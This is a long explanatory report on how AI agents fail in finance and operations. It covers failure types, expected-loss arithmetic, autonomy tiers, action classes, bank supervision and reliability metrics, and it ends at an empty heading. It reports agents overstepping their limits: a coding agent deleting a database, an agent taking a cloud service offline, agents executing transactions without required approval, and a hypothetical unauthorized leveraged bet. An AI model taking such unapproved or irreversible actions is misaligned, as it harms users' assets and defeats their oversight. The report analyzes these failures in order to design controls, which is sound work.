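# Non-delivery, misexecution and irreversible commitment by AI agents in finance and operations

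## The three failures and how they differ from a model error

An AI agent is a system in which a language model carries out tasks by operating other software, such as a web browser, a company database or a payment service. Businesses and individuals now give agents whole jobs, such as changing program code, preparing tax returns, answering customers and moving money. A job here means a task with stated terms and a result that someone can check against them.

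A failed job can leave the user in different positions. In *non-delivery*, the agreed result is missing, incomplete or late. In *misexecution*, the agent takes an action that differs from the one the user agreed to. An *irreversible commitment* binds the user, or destroys or transfers something the user owns, and the user cannot undo it without unacceptable expense or effort.

Non-delivery, misexecution and irreversible commitment are outcomes that can have almost any cause, including a mistake by the model, a payment service outage or an instruction that left out the currency. Many model errors cause no loss because a person or another program catches them first. The practical question for anyone handing a job to an agent is when a model's error will cause a loss.

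### How an agent works

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. A developer turns it into an agent by connecting it to tools, which are outside programs the model can invoke by writing a request in a fixed format, known as a tool call. Some tool calls only read information, for example by searching a site or reading a table, and others change something, for example by sending a payment. Many tools require an account, so the agent also needs credentials, such as a password, an access key or a stored permission to act as the user.

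The agent runs in a loop. The surrounding software passes the job to the model, the model writes a tool call, the software executes the call and returns the result as new text, and the model writes the next call. The loop ends when the model outputs that the job is finished or the software reaches a limit on time or steps. The closing message ("I have sent the payment") is also generated text, so it may not match the end state, which is the actual condition of the account or database once the agent stops.

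OpenAI's Dots show how much access an ordinary user can now give an AI agent. These assistants inside ChatGPT can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. In December 2026, OpenAI extended them from its $100-a-month plan to its $20 plan (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Each dot has its own computer and keeps working between conversations, and the user chooses what it may do unasked, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. Dots can now also sign in to websites through a password manager (Ortiz, 2026, *Dots opens up*). OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* includes an everyday example in which a dot finds a recently bought television on sale for $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

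### Four cases, and a missing taxonomy

Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Trust*, look at such arrangements from the side of the person who pays. They work at Microsoft Research, Columbia University, Google DeepMind and two companies active in agent commerce, and their main purpose is to propose a payment standard that borrows escrow and underwriting from finance. They motivate it with four cases:

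- A coding agent changes the code that runs a live service. A subtle error can spread into outages, corrupted data and expensive recovery work.
- A tax-filing agent prepares and submits a return. An error can bring penalties, an audit, a delayed reimbursement or a legal dispute.
- A customer-service agent answers inquiries for a company. A wrong answer or an unauthorized promise can end in a contract dispute or trouble with a regulator.
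- A financial agent exchanges currency or trades. It acts directly on the user's assets, so one failure can be an immediate loss.

In each case, the user could lose far more than the price of the service. The user also has to grant access to something valuable before they can check the work. The exposure before verification is what they can lose in that interval.

Hua and colleagues name the three failures only in passing. They list "non-delivery" and "misexecution" among product-level failures, next to financial loss and misalignment with the user's intent, and mention "irreversible commitment" when describing what can happen to assets once an agent has access to them. They don't formally define any of the three or offer a taxonomy, so the three questions used to arrange the failures below are this report's own and are not established in the literature.

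Most formal taxonomies sort failures by where or how they arise. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) lists fifteen failure modes, grouped by whether the problem starts in the model's reasoning, its input or the operations around it. The categories in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) include a plan that diverges from the task, execution that departs from the plan, and failure to recognize when to stop. Engineers need this kind of sorting to repair the system, but it is less useful to a customer with the wrong balance, because a single cause, such as a wrong value in a tool call, can delay a payment, send it to the wrong place or lose it permanently. Sorting by outcome shows what happened to the customer's money but gives the engineer little information about what to fix.

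### Three questions

1. Did the agent produce the agreed result, complete and on time? If not, the job is a case of non-delivery, whether or not the agent reports success.
2. Did the agent do anything that differs from what the user agreed to, in kind, amount, target, timing or number of times? If so, it is a case of misexecution.
3. Can anyone restore what changed, and if so who, at what cost and until when? If nobody can at a cost the user would accept, the agent has made an irreversible commitment.

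The three failures are ordered by how much the user has to know to identify them. The user needs the agreement and the end state to check for non-delivery. Finding misexecution takes a record of everything the agent did, because an extra payment may sit in an account nobody thought to check. Identifying an irreversible commitment requires knowing the rules of the bank, the tax office and whoever received the money, since those rules determine whether a change can be reversed.

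Hua and colleagues use a running example in which a user, Andy, tells his assistant to exchange $10 into Canadian dollars, from a named account and by a deadline, for a small fee payable on success. Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, imagines the exchange at $10,000, with an agent that misreads the parameters and loses everything on an unauthorized leveraged bet (a bet with borrowed money). The table uses the $10,000 sum and an assumed cost of 1% per exchange.

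| What happened | Agreed result | Departure from the terms | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's request timed out and the US dollars never moved | Missing | None | Nothing to restore; Andy can try again at a later rate |
| The agent bought Australian dollars | Missing | Wrong currency | One more exchange, about $100 |
| The agent exchanged $10,000 twice | Present | Wrong number of times | Sell the surplus; about $200 for the unwanted round trip |
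| The agent sent the money to the agreed exchange service, which collapsed before paying out | Missing | None | Perhaps a claim in the insolvency |
| The agent lost the money on a leveraged bet | Missing | Wrong kind of action | None |

Movements in the exchange rate would add a separate gain or loss. A check that only looks for the Canadian dollars would miss the double exchange. A late exchange is non-delivery once the deadline passes, and it is also misexecution in timing if the agent then goes ahead the next morning without asking.

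The classes overlap. Irreversible commitment does so by its nature, because it concerns the consequences of what an agent did or failed to do, while non-delivery and misexecution concern the act or omission itself. The collapsed exchange service is non-delivery with an irreversible transfer, and the leveraged bet combines all three. A wire transfer that goes where the user wanted may be just as final, but it is not a failure. *AgentDoG* (2026) supports separating failures from their consequences, since it lists an agent's failure modes separately from the real-world harm that results. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) instead counts "irreversible actions without confirmation" as a form of execution error. The error there seems to be the missing confirmation, which is serious because the action can't be reversed.

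Whether a cost is acceptable also depends on the particular user. Spending $100 to repair a $10,000 exchange is a nuisance, but spending that much to repair a $100 exchange is unreasonable. Time matters too, since a bank may cancel a pending payment on request in the afternoon but be unable to recall it the next day.

### When an error stays contained

Hua and colleagues contrast the financial agent's immediate loss with "a contained degradation in model performance". Contained degradation is a drop in the quality of a model's output that is caught or corrected before it changes anything outside the system. A product-level failure is defined by its outcome for the user, whichever component caused it.

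Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, distinguish mistakes in conversation from mistakes in action. A chatbot's user can notice a mistake and discard the answer before it affects anything else, but an agent's mistake can delete a record or trigger a payment, which no later output can undo. They give two further reasons why errors go uncaught. Later steps depend on unverified assumptions made at an early step, and an agent usually proceeds without recording what it did not know, so a person never gets a chance to object.

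This seems right as a description of typical cases, but a chatbot's errors can also have effects outside the conversation. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists invented precedents in legal briefs and a non-existent reduced fare for bereaved passengers among documented failures. These errors were only text, but they had consequences because people relied on them. Many agent errors, meanwhile, have no outside effect. For example, a model may write a malformed payment request, which the payment service rejects, and then write a correct one. Whether an error is contained depends on whether something can stop the model's output before it changes anything in the world. A product-level failure may also involve no model error. Vinay describes external tools that fail even though the model called them correctly, and notes that people often blame the model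 anyway.

Whoever deploys the agent chooses much of what stands between a model error and the harm it causes. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for this. It analyzes 695 incidents from two public repositories and begins with three. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot repeatedly declared its love to a journalist, who could close the window. In 2025, a coding agent from the firm Replit deleted a company founder's database, and the founder learned of it afterwards. Amazon's agent Kiro took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours, cutting off people who had never used the agent.

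Wang and colleagues derived twelve failure modes from the whole set of incidents. All twelve occurred both when users took part in each step and when the agent led, but the form of the failure, its reach and whether anyone could undo it varied with autonomy. They conclude that what a person can know, see, stop and undo depends not only on the model but also on how much the agent completes between points of human involvement. They infer this from press accounts, which seldom record an agent's permissions or approval rules. They could sort autonomy into only two bands, and they could not use a collection of incidents to test one model under different deployments.

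Still, a single product illustrates the mechanism. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) explains that Dots agents pay through a digital wallet that hides the card details from them and requires a security check for every purchase. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that the user reviews the items and total, picks a card, and approves with a face or fingerprint scan. If the model puts the wrong printer in the basket and the user notices during this review, they can decline the purchase and lose only a minute.

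OpenAI expects that users will later approve purchases in advance, within limits on spending, category or time. With advance approval, the same mistake by the same model would lead to delivery of the wrong printer. The user might then get the money back through the card's dispute protections, which are also part of the deployment and which the wallet preserves for eligible disputes.

An approval screen limits errors only while the user keeps reading it. Wang and colleagues cite older research in which people assigned to check automated recommendations came to accept them without real scrutiny.

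### What five failures in a hundred cost

Suppose two agents each have a success rate of 95%. One writes reports for $2 each, and when it fails, the customer has paid for nothing. The other makes $1,000 transfers, and when it fails, the money goes to the wrong account and can't be recovered. Over 100 jobs, each agent fails five times, so users lose $10 on reports and $5,000 on transfers.

The quantity that separates them is the expected loss per job, which is the sum, over the types of failure, of each type's probability times the loss it causes:

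Expected loss = p₁ × L₁ + p₂ × L₂ + … + pₙ × Lₙ

Here p₁ is the probability of the first type of failure and L₁ is the loss when it happens, and so on through all n types. The types must not overlap, so a transfer that is both late and misdirected counts once, as its own type. With a single type of failure, the expected loss per job is 0.05 × $2 = $0.10 for the reports and 0.05 × $1,000 = $50 for the transfers.

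Separating failures into more types makes the sum more informative. Suppose that of the five transfers in every hundred that fail, three never leave the account and cost the user a $5 late fee each, one goes to the wrong place but the bank recovers it for $30, and one cannot be recovered. The expected loss is then 0.03 × $5 + 0.01 × $30 + 0.01 × $1,000, or $10.45 per transfer. The failure rate is unchanged, but the expected loss is about a fifth of what it was, and nearly all of it comes from the one unrecoverable transfer. A developer who eliminated the three late-fee failures would raise the success rate to 98% but save users an average of only 15 cents per transfer.

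Common ways of scoring agents don't capture this distinction. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite Kapoor and colleagues' observation that graders for web agents give the same zero to an agent that declines to act and to one that leaks the user's credit card. Hua and colleagues use a different simplification. In their simulation, a failure without insurance always costs the user the whole principal, which is the money given to the agent to do the job. That is a reasonable worst case for a transfer, but it doesn't fit an exchange into the wrong currency, because the user still has the converted money.

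The formula requires estimates of the probabilities and losses, and Hua and colleagues argue that the total loss is hard to bound in advance once an agent has access to funds, code or credentials. The loss from a failed $1,000 transfer is at most about $1,000 only if the agent could not have reached the rest of the account. An average also does not account for who can bear the loss. A bank that makes a million transfers can treat an average loss of $50 per transfer as an expense, but a tenant making a single transfer to pay the rent will lose either all of it or nothing.

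### Randomness and error

Hua and colleagues argue for financial protection on the grounds that language models are inherently stochastic. As Hua told Lichtenberg, "probability is not a guarantee". No training procedure can fully remove the possibility of failure, they say, and technical safeguards can offer only probable reliability.

The claim is true in a literal sense. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software draws one at random. In the standard design, no token has a probability of zero, so every possible tool call, including a ruinous one, has some chance of appearing. But that chance can be too small to matter, and developers can exclude unlikely tokens or have the software always choose the most likely one.

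Always choosing the most likely token removes the deliberate randomness but not the errors. A model that misreads an ambiguous account number will then tend to misread it the same way every time. Randomness also doesn't have to cause errors, since some standard sorting algorithms make random choices and still always return a correctly sorted list. Variation between runs is a real problem for agents, though, mainly because it reduces the value of a single successful test. Vinay cites work in which outputs on multi-step reasoning tasks diverged by more than 20–30%.

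Deterministic software also fails. A payroll program with last year's tax table underpays the same people every month. If insurance for agents makes sense, it is for the same reasons it does for contractors and accountants, not because agents are stochastic.

The conclusion mostly holds, but for other reasons. Instructions in ordinary language leave things out, outside services break, and nobody can list in advance every situation an agent will meet. Bengio and colleagues found that even developers often cannot anticipate specific failures or demonstrate that they will not occur, and that no combination of methods yet ensures the reliability that critical domains require. This finding applies to the methods of early 2026 and does not prove that such reliability is impossible, so later methods could overturn it.

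A product can rule out some kinds of failure even if its model is fallible. For example, a payment service that blocks all transfers above $500 will block them whatever the model outputs. The limit might contain a bug, and it won't stop a wrong transfer of $400, but it can prevent one type of loss in a way that no amount of training could guarantee. Hua and colleagues' claim that technical safeguards alone cannot eliminate product-level risks is therefore persuasive for the risks taken together, but wrong for some individual risks.

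A model developer could fairly object that this attention to deployments and payouts neglects the obvious remedy of better models, which would prevent most product failures because most begin as model errors. That is plausible, though none of the taxonomies here counts failures by cause in a way that would establish "most". There is little dispute that better models reduce failures. Bengio and colleagues report that AI systems generally became more reliable over the year to February 2026, with fabricated information less common. Hua and colleagues concede that more reliable models would make claims rarer and smaller, and protection cheaper.

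A better model can still increase users' expected losses if they respond by letting it do more. If the failure rate on $1,000 transfers falls from 5 in 100 to 1 in 100, and a failure still loses the whole sum, the expected loss drops from $50 to $10 per transfer. But if the improvement leads a user to let the agent move $10,000 at a time, the expected loss rises to $100 per transfer.

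## Sorting a job by what can be lost and what can be undone

A user decides what to hand over before the job starts, without knowing whether the agent will fail. They can still work out what the agent will be able to access and which of its actions they could reverse.

### Fee-only and fund-involving jobs

Hua and colleagues sort jobs by what the user must hand over before the work can be checked. In a *fee-only* job, such as preparing slides or writing a report, the user hands over only the fee. A third party can hold it until someone has checked the work, so the user doesn't pay for a bad result. In a *fund-involving* job, such as trading, the agent needs the user's principal, or authority over it, before there is any result to check, so holding back the fee does little to protect the user. The fee in their example is $2. If the agent had $10,000 to exchange and lost it, refunding that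 fee would cover 0.02% of the loss.

Applying the division requires answering only one question, and it works well for jobs where the user can lose only what they hand over. It works less well for tax filing. Hua and colleagues treat tax filing as fee-only and limit the user's exposure to the service fee, even though their own tax-filing case includes penalties. A footnote explains that they consider only monetary assets, to keep the model of losses clear, but this doesn't explain the omission, since tax penalties are also monetary. The division leaves them out because the taxpayer never hands that money to the agent.

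Access to credentials, code, datasets or operational permissions can also lead to a loss even when no principal is involved. An agent that holds a password can do whatever the password's owner could do with it, and changing the password later only prevents further use. Someone can steal data by copying it, leaving the owner's copy in place. A coding agent that costs $20 a month could take down a shop's checkout for a day. An agent that signs or promises something in a user's name puts the user's legal standing at risk, since the user may owe money or face questions long after the job has ended.

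### Four limits on a deployed agent

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a finer scheme for banks and other financial firms. For each agent, a firm would state the limits within which that agent works reliably, in a form that someone else can test. The paper is a working draft from MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks, and its lead author is a former acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks.

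The statement covers a deployed system, meaning the model together with its tools, credentials and settings. The same product is a different risk when it has read-only access to a test environment and when it holds the keys to live accounts. For a deployment D, the scope of the claim is

S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

T is the autonomy tier, O is the operating domain, A⁺ lists the classes of action the agent may take, A⁻ lists those it may not, and C is the control envelope. A⁺ and A⁻ together form one axis, so there are four axes.

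The autonomy tier describes how much the agent does alone and who takes over when it cannot continue:

- At T0, the agent can only read or suggest, and a person does the task.
- At T1, it helps with single actions, and a person starts each one.
- At T2, it works through several steps, but a person approves every material action.
- At T3, it handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard.
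- At T4, it acts within fixed limits with no approval at the time. Software blocks anything outside those limits, and the system has to bring itself to a tested safe state if it cannot go on.

A deployment whose limits nobody has specified gets the status U, for unprofiled. The tiers, which come from driving automation, don't rank agents by risk. Hsu and colleagues note that a well-designed T4 system may be safer than a T3 system whose human backup is inattentive. They also move an agent from T2 to T3 if the logs show people approving its actions by reflex.

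An agent's operating domain is the setting where it is meant to work, including the task, data, customers, jurisdiction and consequences of failure. Hsu and colleagues list 52 candidate uses in finance, from handling complaints to margin calls, and expect the list to grow. An agent should stop when a request falls outside its domain. For example, an agent that researches markets should refuse to act on a margin call.

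The control envelope is the set of controls that contain the agent, such as spending caps, approval steps, logs, a separate test environment and a way to roll back changes. The draft lists 55 of these controls. Under the draft, the firm and its regulators choose which ones to use, and the only test is whether the controls exist in the running system as well as on paper.

One example in the draft is a coding agent at tier T2 that works on a firm's internal software. It may read and analyze code, draft changes and open a *pull request*, a proposed change that waits for someone to accept it. It may not merge the change (accept it into the shared code), deploy it to a live service, alter access controls or read secrets such as passwords. The claim holds for a month, or until the model, the tools or the controls change materially.

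### Twelve classes of action

Hsu and colleagues grade the possible actions by how hard they are to reverse and how much follows from them.

| Class | Examples | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|
| A1 Read or retrieve | Query transactions, search a policy | Not applicable |
| A2 Analyze or compute | Score, simulate, reconcile in memory | Not applicable |
| A3 Draft for a person | Emails, code, draft filings | Fully reversible |
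| A4 Recommend or route | Suggest a decision, escalate a case | Fully reversible |
| A5 Write internally | Case notes, tickets, a pull request | Reversible |
| A6 Submit or commit internally | Merge code, close a case | Semi-reversible |
| A7 Communicate externally | Notify a customer, publish | Hard to reverse |
| A8 Transact within bounds | Block a card, trade within a cancel window | Partially reversible |
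| A9 Move funds | Release a wire, execute a payment | Irreversible |
| A10 File with a regulator | Submit a return, report suspicious activity | Irreversible, with legal effect |
| A11 Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions, deploy to a live service | Irreversible and risk-amplifying |
| A12 Delegate or spawn | Create sub-agents, grant credentials to another agent | Amplifying |

A firm should classify an agent by what its access permits, even if its instructions are narrower. An agent told only to draft refund letters can still take A7 actions if it is connected to a working email account. Under Hsu and colleagues' test, a claim about actions fails if the agent's access rights cover any class outside A⁺. Their example is a policy that specifies read-only access while the agent's credential also allows writing.

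The order is rough. A8 is easier to reverse than A7, and "amplifying" describes how far an error can spread, not whether anyone can undo it. Some requests also belong to two classes. At a firm where merging code automatically deploys it, an agent with permission for A6 also has A11, even if its documented permissions don't include A11.

### Read-only agents, one-click wires and chains of agents

Suppose a bank runs two agents. One reads transaction records overnight, unsupervised. The other prepares wire transfers, and an employee releases each with one click. The first has more autonomy, but if it misreads a record, no balance changes, and the mistake causes a loss only if a person or another program acts on it. If the second enters the wrong account number and the employee clicks, the money leaves the bank. Hsu and colleagues therefore rate the read-only agent as lower risk, considering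 actions alone.

If the description is taken literally, the wire assistant only drafts for a person, which is class A3 and fully reversible. The comparison makes sense if the bank classifies the agent and the button together as one system that moves funds. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises US national banks, similarly notes in a framework for its examiners that a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting.

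The read-only agent's advantage depends on what it reads and where it can send it. Hsu and colleagues accept that sensitive data can raise its risk materially, and they record this separately, but they mark reading "not applicable" without counting leaks through security flaws. That is a large omission for anyone whose main worry is disclosure. An agent that reads customer files and can also search the web can pass on what it has read through its search queries, which go to an outside company.

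Several agents together can also do something that none of them could do alone. In the draft's example, one agent retrieves data, another constructs a transaction and a third submits it. In a system that pays suppliers, for instance, the first could read invoices but not write anything, the second could turn text into payment orders but not reach the bank, and the third could submit finished orders but not create them. A reviewer who checked each agent's permissions separately might find them all acceptable, even though a forged invoice that reaches the first agent can result in the third submitting a payment.

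Accounts departments divide work in the same way to prevent fraud. This protects the firm because each employee is supposed to question what the previous one passed on. A chain of agents without such checks offers no comparable protection. Hsu and colleagues would classify the chain by what it can do as a whole, here A9, and test it as a whole.

### What it takes to undo an action

A label such as "partially reversible" is vague. Hsu and colleagues are a little more specific when they mention a cancel window in class A8 and ask whether someone can reverse an action without a heavy penalty. The user needs to know how long reversal is possible, what it costs, whose consent it requires, and what effects remain afterwards. This four-part breakdown is a practical aid, not a published standard.

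The window for undoing an action opens when the agent acts, so it helps only if the user notices the mistake before it closes. If a broker allows thirty minutes to cancel a trade and the firm checks its trades at six each evening, the check comes too late to cancel anything the agent traded before half past five.

Undoing an action can take labor and have side effects, as well as incur charges. Restoring a database from last night's backup may take an engineer an afternoon, and it erases every order placed since the backup.

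A user who can reverse an action alone is in a much stronger position than one who needs someone else's consent. Anyone can close their own pull request, but recovering money sent to a stranger by mistake may require the stranger's cooperation or action by a bank or court.

Some effects remain after an action is fully reversed. An agent that opens a confidential folder to the whole company can restore the original permissions in seconds, but anyone who has already read the files will still know what is in them. This is probably the best reason for calling permission changes irreversible, as class A11 does.

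These four parts help to estimate the loss L that the expected-loss formula needs for each type of failure. If a reversal either works or fails completely, the average loss from one failure is

L = q × (c + r) + (1 − q) × V

Here q is the probability that the user notices within the window and obtains any consent they need, c is the cost of the reversal, r is the value of the damage that remains after it, and V is the loss if nobody reverses the action. Take a misdirected transfer of $1,000, with a 60% chance of recovery, a $30 bank charge and a $5 late fee that the user cannot reclaim. L is then 0.6 × $35 + 0.4 × $1,000, or $421. An alert that raised the chance of recovery to 90% would reduce L by $289.50, while halving the bank's charge would reduce it by $9. When V is much larger than c, as it usually is for payments, the user gains most by noticing sooner.

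### Four jobs compared

The table sorts four common jobs by class, by what the user could lose before checking the result, and by how long the user has to undo it. The sums are invented.

| Job | Class | Exposure before verification | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a pull request | A5 | Whatever the agent's access to the code lets it read or change | Until someone merges it |
| Send a customer an $80 refund offer | A7 | $80 for each customer who gets the offer, plus any dispute | Short, and often over once the customer accepts |
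| Submit a tax return | A10 | Penalties, interest and the personal data in the return | Any period the tax authority allows for corrections |
| Release a $5,000 wire | A9 | $5,000, plus whatever else the agent can reach in the account | Usually until the bank executes the order |

Only the wire clearly hands over principal, so the fee-only test would group the other three jobs together, though they have little in common. Closing a pull request takes a minute and needs nobody's permission. The main thing closing it can't undo is the leak of a secret, such as a password that the agent pasted into the pull request and a colleague or an outsider copied.

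For the refund offer, the number of recipients matters more than the amount. An agent that sends one customer's offer to 10,000 customers exposes the company to $800,000 in claims, even though no money has left its account. The company can send a second message to withdraw the offer, but customers will still have the first, and once they have accepted, the company may need their agreement to cancel.

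The class numbers put the tax return above the wire, but many users would reverse that order. A taxpayer can often file a correction, although the original stays on record. The sender of an executed wire generally depends on the recipient or the recipient's bank to return the money. A taxpayer who corrects a $300 error next month has lost less than someone whose $5,000 has gone to a stranger. The classes help identify which step of a job deserves attention, but they rank jobs poorly by expected loss, since a $5 wire and a $5 million wire are both A9.

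A user can often delegate most of a job and keep the step that is hard to reverse. Hsu and colleagues describe an imaginary bank whose agent investigates payments that have gone wrong. The agent may read, analyze, draft and write internal notes, but it has no permission to move money or contact anyone outside the bank. This makes the process somewhat slower, because an employee still has to release each corrected payment.

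### A common vocabulary and SR 26-2

A firm could sort its own agents this way, but Hsu and colleagues want a shared scheme because customers, boards and regulators currently have to rely on each firm to describe its agents in its own terms. The number of agents makes this harder. The bank BNY reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents, and many institutions struggle to list consistently which agents they run and what each may do. An agent's limits can also change without anyone deciding to change them, for instance when a supplier updates the model. Hsu and colleagues fear that if a serious incident comes before a common framework, regulators will respond with crude rules that also block useful agents.

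They also point to a gap in US supervision. Banks have long used *model risk management* to check that quantitative models, such as those for credit losses, work as intended and aren't misused. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, known as SR 26-2, which replaced the 2011 guidance. According to Hsu and colleagues, it leaves out generative and agentic AI and so creates a "vacuum" in supervisory expectations.

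The three agencies do exclude such models from the guidance, in a footnote that calls them "novel and rapidly evolving". They add there that a bank's existing risk management and governance should guide its choice of controls for whatever the guidance does not cover. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell concludes that banks' agents remain subject to the general expectations for risk management. "Vacuum" is therefore too strong, although banks did lose a specific text to work from. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* is closer to the view of Hsu and colleagues, since it finds that bankers must sort out many concerns about agents for themselves.

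Including agents in the guidance would have changed less than the dispute suggests. The guidance is not binding, even for the banks and models it covers. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and they will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it, though they may still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The guidance also defines a model as a method that turns data into "quantitative estimates". A wire transfer fits that definition poorly, unlike a credit score, so an agent that moves money would need other rules in any case.

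Regulators have since begun to fill the gap. In the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, the OCC (2026) announced that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of generative and agentic AI. In November, the OCC released *Super Intelligence* (2026), the examiner framework that compares simple and sophisticated systems. The title follows an executive order in using "super intelligence" for what US law calls artificial intelligence. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists reversibility, autonomy and the scope of permissions among the factors a bank may use to classify an agent, and notes that the framework sets no enforceable requirements.

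State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. In September, Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reported that the agencies' umbrella group had published its own risk tiers for examiners. The OCC's framework includes another set of tiers. Banks have more guidance than they had in April, but if anything, the case for a common vocabulary is stronger.

### Untested parts of the scheme

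Hsu and colleagues have yet to test their proposed scheme. They plan first to check whether two institutions would describe the same agent in the same words, which there is reason to doubt. An agent that reads records alone overnight could be T0, because it has no power to act, or T4, because nobody approves what it does. A refund offer is A7 if the agent only sends the message, but arguably A9 if the customer's acceptance triggers the payment automatically. Firms also have an incentive to choose whichever reading looks safer, as Hsu and colleagues acknowledge in the draft.

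The reversibility column is based on judgment. The draft has no figures on how often banks recover misdirected wires, how long a bad merge stays in place, or what either costs. A user would need these figures for q and c in the formula above. Firms probably already have some of them in their records of payment recalls and rolled-back software releases.

It is also unknown whether an agent's profile would predict real incidents. Hsu and colleagues list as open questions which of its measures best predict them and which changes to an agent require a complete new evaluation. If profiles prove expensive and don't help anyone make a decision, their plan allows stopping at the second of five phases. Some firms may not get that far, because institutions with a mix of older systems can find it hard to list every tool an agent can use. For those firms, the draft recommends scrutinizing the agent closely,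 whatever tier they claim for it.

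## Testing an agent before giving it authority

Sorting a job shows what a failure could cost, but a user also needs to know how often the agent will fail. Developers usually report only the average share of test tasks that an agent completes. That figure leaves out what each failure costs, as the comparison of $2 reports and $1,000 transfers showed, and whether the agent fails on the same tasks every time.

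The agent with the higher average completion rate may also be the one that acts without approval more often. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) tested four models on office work at two simulated banks. On the 25 tasks that involved a simulated colleague, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 44% of its attempts and Grok 4.7 completed 36.5%. Rupawalla also audited nine of those tasks and found that Opus acted without the required approval in 11 of the 61 attempts where it executed a transaction, while Grok did so in none of its 67. A bank whose main worry was unauthorized payments would have reason to prefer Grok despite its lower completion rate.

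### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two measures describe repeated attempts. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

An agent that succeeds half the time has a 99.6% chance of succeeding at least once in eight independent attempts (pass@8) and a 0.4% chance of succeeding in all eight (pass^8). pass@k suits work where someone can compare several results and keep the best, as when a coding agent drafts eight fixes for a team to try. It doesn't suit payments, because a company can't send eight wires and then keep only the correct one. *FraudBench* (2026) credits pass^k to τ-bench ("tau-bench"), a test of customer-service agents that Yao and colleagues introduced in 2024.

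pass^k falls quickly as jobs accumulate. Someone who delegates one job each working day hands over about 20 a month. At 95% per job, the chance that all 20 succeed is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. At 99% per job, it is about 82%. A 95% chance of a month without failures requires a success rate of about 99.7%.

These figures assume that the jobs are independent, which may be wrong. Suppose an agent averages 95% because it always succeeds at 95% of job types and always fails at the rest. A user who gives it the same job 20 times has a 95% chance of 20 successes and a 5% chance of 20 failures, and a single trial run would show which to expect. A trial run is much less informative if the agent fails at random.

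Testers estimate pass^k by repeating each task. Rupawalla ran each one eight times. If c of the eight attempts succeeded, the estimate for that task is C(c, k) / C(8, k), the share of sets of k attempts that all succeeded. With six successes, pass^2 is 15/28, or 54%. The table averages the results over the 25 tasks with a simulated colleague.

| Model | Average success | At least one success in eight (pass@8) | Eight successes in eight (pass^8) |
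|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44% | 72% | 8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 42.5% | 56% | 20% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 36.5% | 76% | 4% |
| Grok 4.7 | 36.5% | 88% | 0% |

Grok solved the most tasks at least once, but it solved no task every time. Sol had the most tasks it solved every time, even though it solved the fewest at least once. With only 25 tasks, the differences in average success could be due to chance.

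### Four dimensions, twelve measures

pass^k only describes what happens when someone repeats the same task under the same conditions. The fullest attempt to measure the rest is by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They work at Princeton and took their four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have long treated reliability as more than an average.

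| Dimension | Measure | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | A given task always succeeds or always fails |
| | Action mix | Repeated runs use the same kinds of action |
| | Action order | Repeated runs take those actions in the same order |
| | Resources | Cost, time and number of calls vary little |
| Robustness | Faults | The success rate holds up when tools fail |
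| | Environment | It holds up when data formats and field names change |
| | Prompts | It holds up when someone rewords the request |
| Predictability | Calibration | Tasks rated at 80% confidence succeed about 80% of the time |
| | Discrimination | Successes get higher confidence ratings than failures |
| | Brier score | Confidence is close to the outcome on each task |
| Safety | Compliance | Few tasks involve a broken rule |
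| | Harm severity | When the agent breaks a rule, the harm is mild |

All twelve run from 0 to 1. For outcome consistency, the formula is

C = (1/T) × Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

where T is the number of tasks and pₜ is the share of runs of task t that succeeded. With five runs, a task scores 1 for five successes or none, 0.36 for four successes or one, and 0.04 for three or two. Five runs make a rather blunt instrument. An agent that succeeds exactly half the time would average 0.2, because it will sometimes get four or five results the same way by luck.

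An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent under this formula. One of the fifteen agents on Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the team's public scoreboard, completes 16.7% of its tasks, the lowest rate of all, but ranks fifth in outcome consistency. Consistency therefore means little without the success rate. The tracker also includes a correction to the preprint, which gave a score of zero to any task with mixed results, so consistency figures quoted from that version are too low.

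Safety combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how bad the results are:

Safety = 1 − P(violation) × E(severity | violation)

P(violation) is the share of tasks with at least one violation. E(severity | violation) is the average severity of the worst violation in each of those tasks, with weights of 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1.0 for high. If 2 tasks in 100 involve violations, one low and one high, the safety score is 1 − 0.02 × 0.625, or 0.9875. Rabanser and colleagues combine the other three dimensions into an overall reliability score but leave safety out, because an average could hide catastrophic behavior that occurs only 1% of the time.

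### What fifteen models did

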